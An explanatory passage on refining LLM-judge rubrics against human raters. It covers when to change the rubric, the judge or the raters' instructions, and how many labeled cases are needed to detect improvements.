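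The study can't separate lasting standards from reactions to the particular answers, because everyone in a given field saw the same answers. If two groups saw different answers to the same question, criteria that both groups added would probably reflect a lasting standard, while those only one group added would be suspect. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any answers and return later to look for omissions and errors.

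### Change the rubric, the judge or the instructions?

The methods above treat most disagreements as faults in the judge's prompt. Some disagreements have other causes that rewriting the prompt won't fix, so it is worth finding the cause first.

It is best to start by checking whether the raters are consistent. Huynh and colleagues found that the judges matched the overall instruction-following scores significantly better when all three annotators agreed. If raters contradict one another, or themselves when they see the same case again, their disagreement with the judge is weak evidence against the rubric, and collecting more ratings will help more than editing it.

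If the raters agree with one another and the rubric already contains the rule they follow, the problem is the judge. Han and Kim found an example while testing a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the response asks no follow-up questions. Given a response made up entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but recorded the criterion as met. Its explanation applied the rule correctly, so a longer statement of the rule probably wouldn't have helped. It makes more sense to phrase the criterion so that "met" describes something the response does, or to use a different judge. When a judge answers "yes" too often because it receives many questions at once, the remedy is to ask them separately.

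The rubric is the right thing to change when raters agree on a rule that the rubric omits or states ambiguously. For example, a rubric for agents might include helpfulness but omit the requirement that a tool complete the request. Adding that requirement gives the judge information it didn't have.

Sometimes each rater is consistent but follows a different rule. In the EvalGen study, the prompt prohibited hashtags. One participant thought this ruled out listing Nike when the tweet said "#Nike", while another only wanted the model to drop the "#". No rubric can match both, so whoever is responsible for the evaluation has to choose a rule, add it to both the raters' instructions and the judge's rubric, and have the affected cases labeled again. If only the judge's rubric changes, the judge will seem to get worse whenever it correctly departs from an old label.

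Raters can also agree on something that the judge shouldn't copy. For example, a method that revised a rubric to match the LMArena votes against refusals would treat correct refusals of harmful requests as errors. An automatic method can't detect this problem, so a person should read the disagreements, or at least a sample of them, before the rewriting starts.

Testing any change to the rubric takes more cases than most of these studies had. Suppose a new rubric corrects 8% of all verdicts and makes 3% wrong, for a net gain of five points. A researcher would need about 340 labeled cases, not used in any round of revision, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. RubricForge's τ-bench test showed a gain of about the same size but had only 62 cases.
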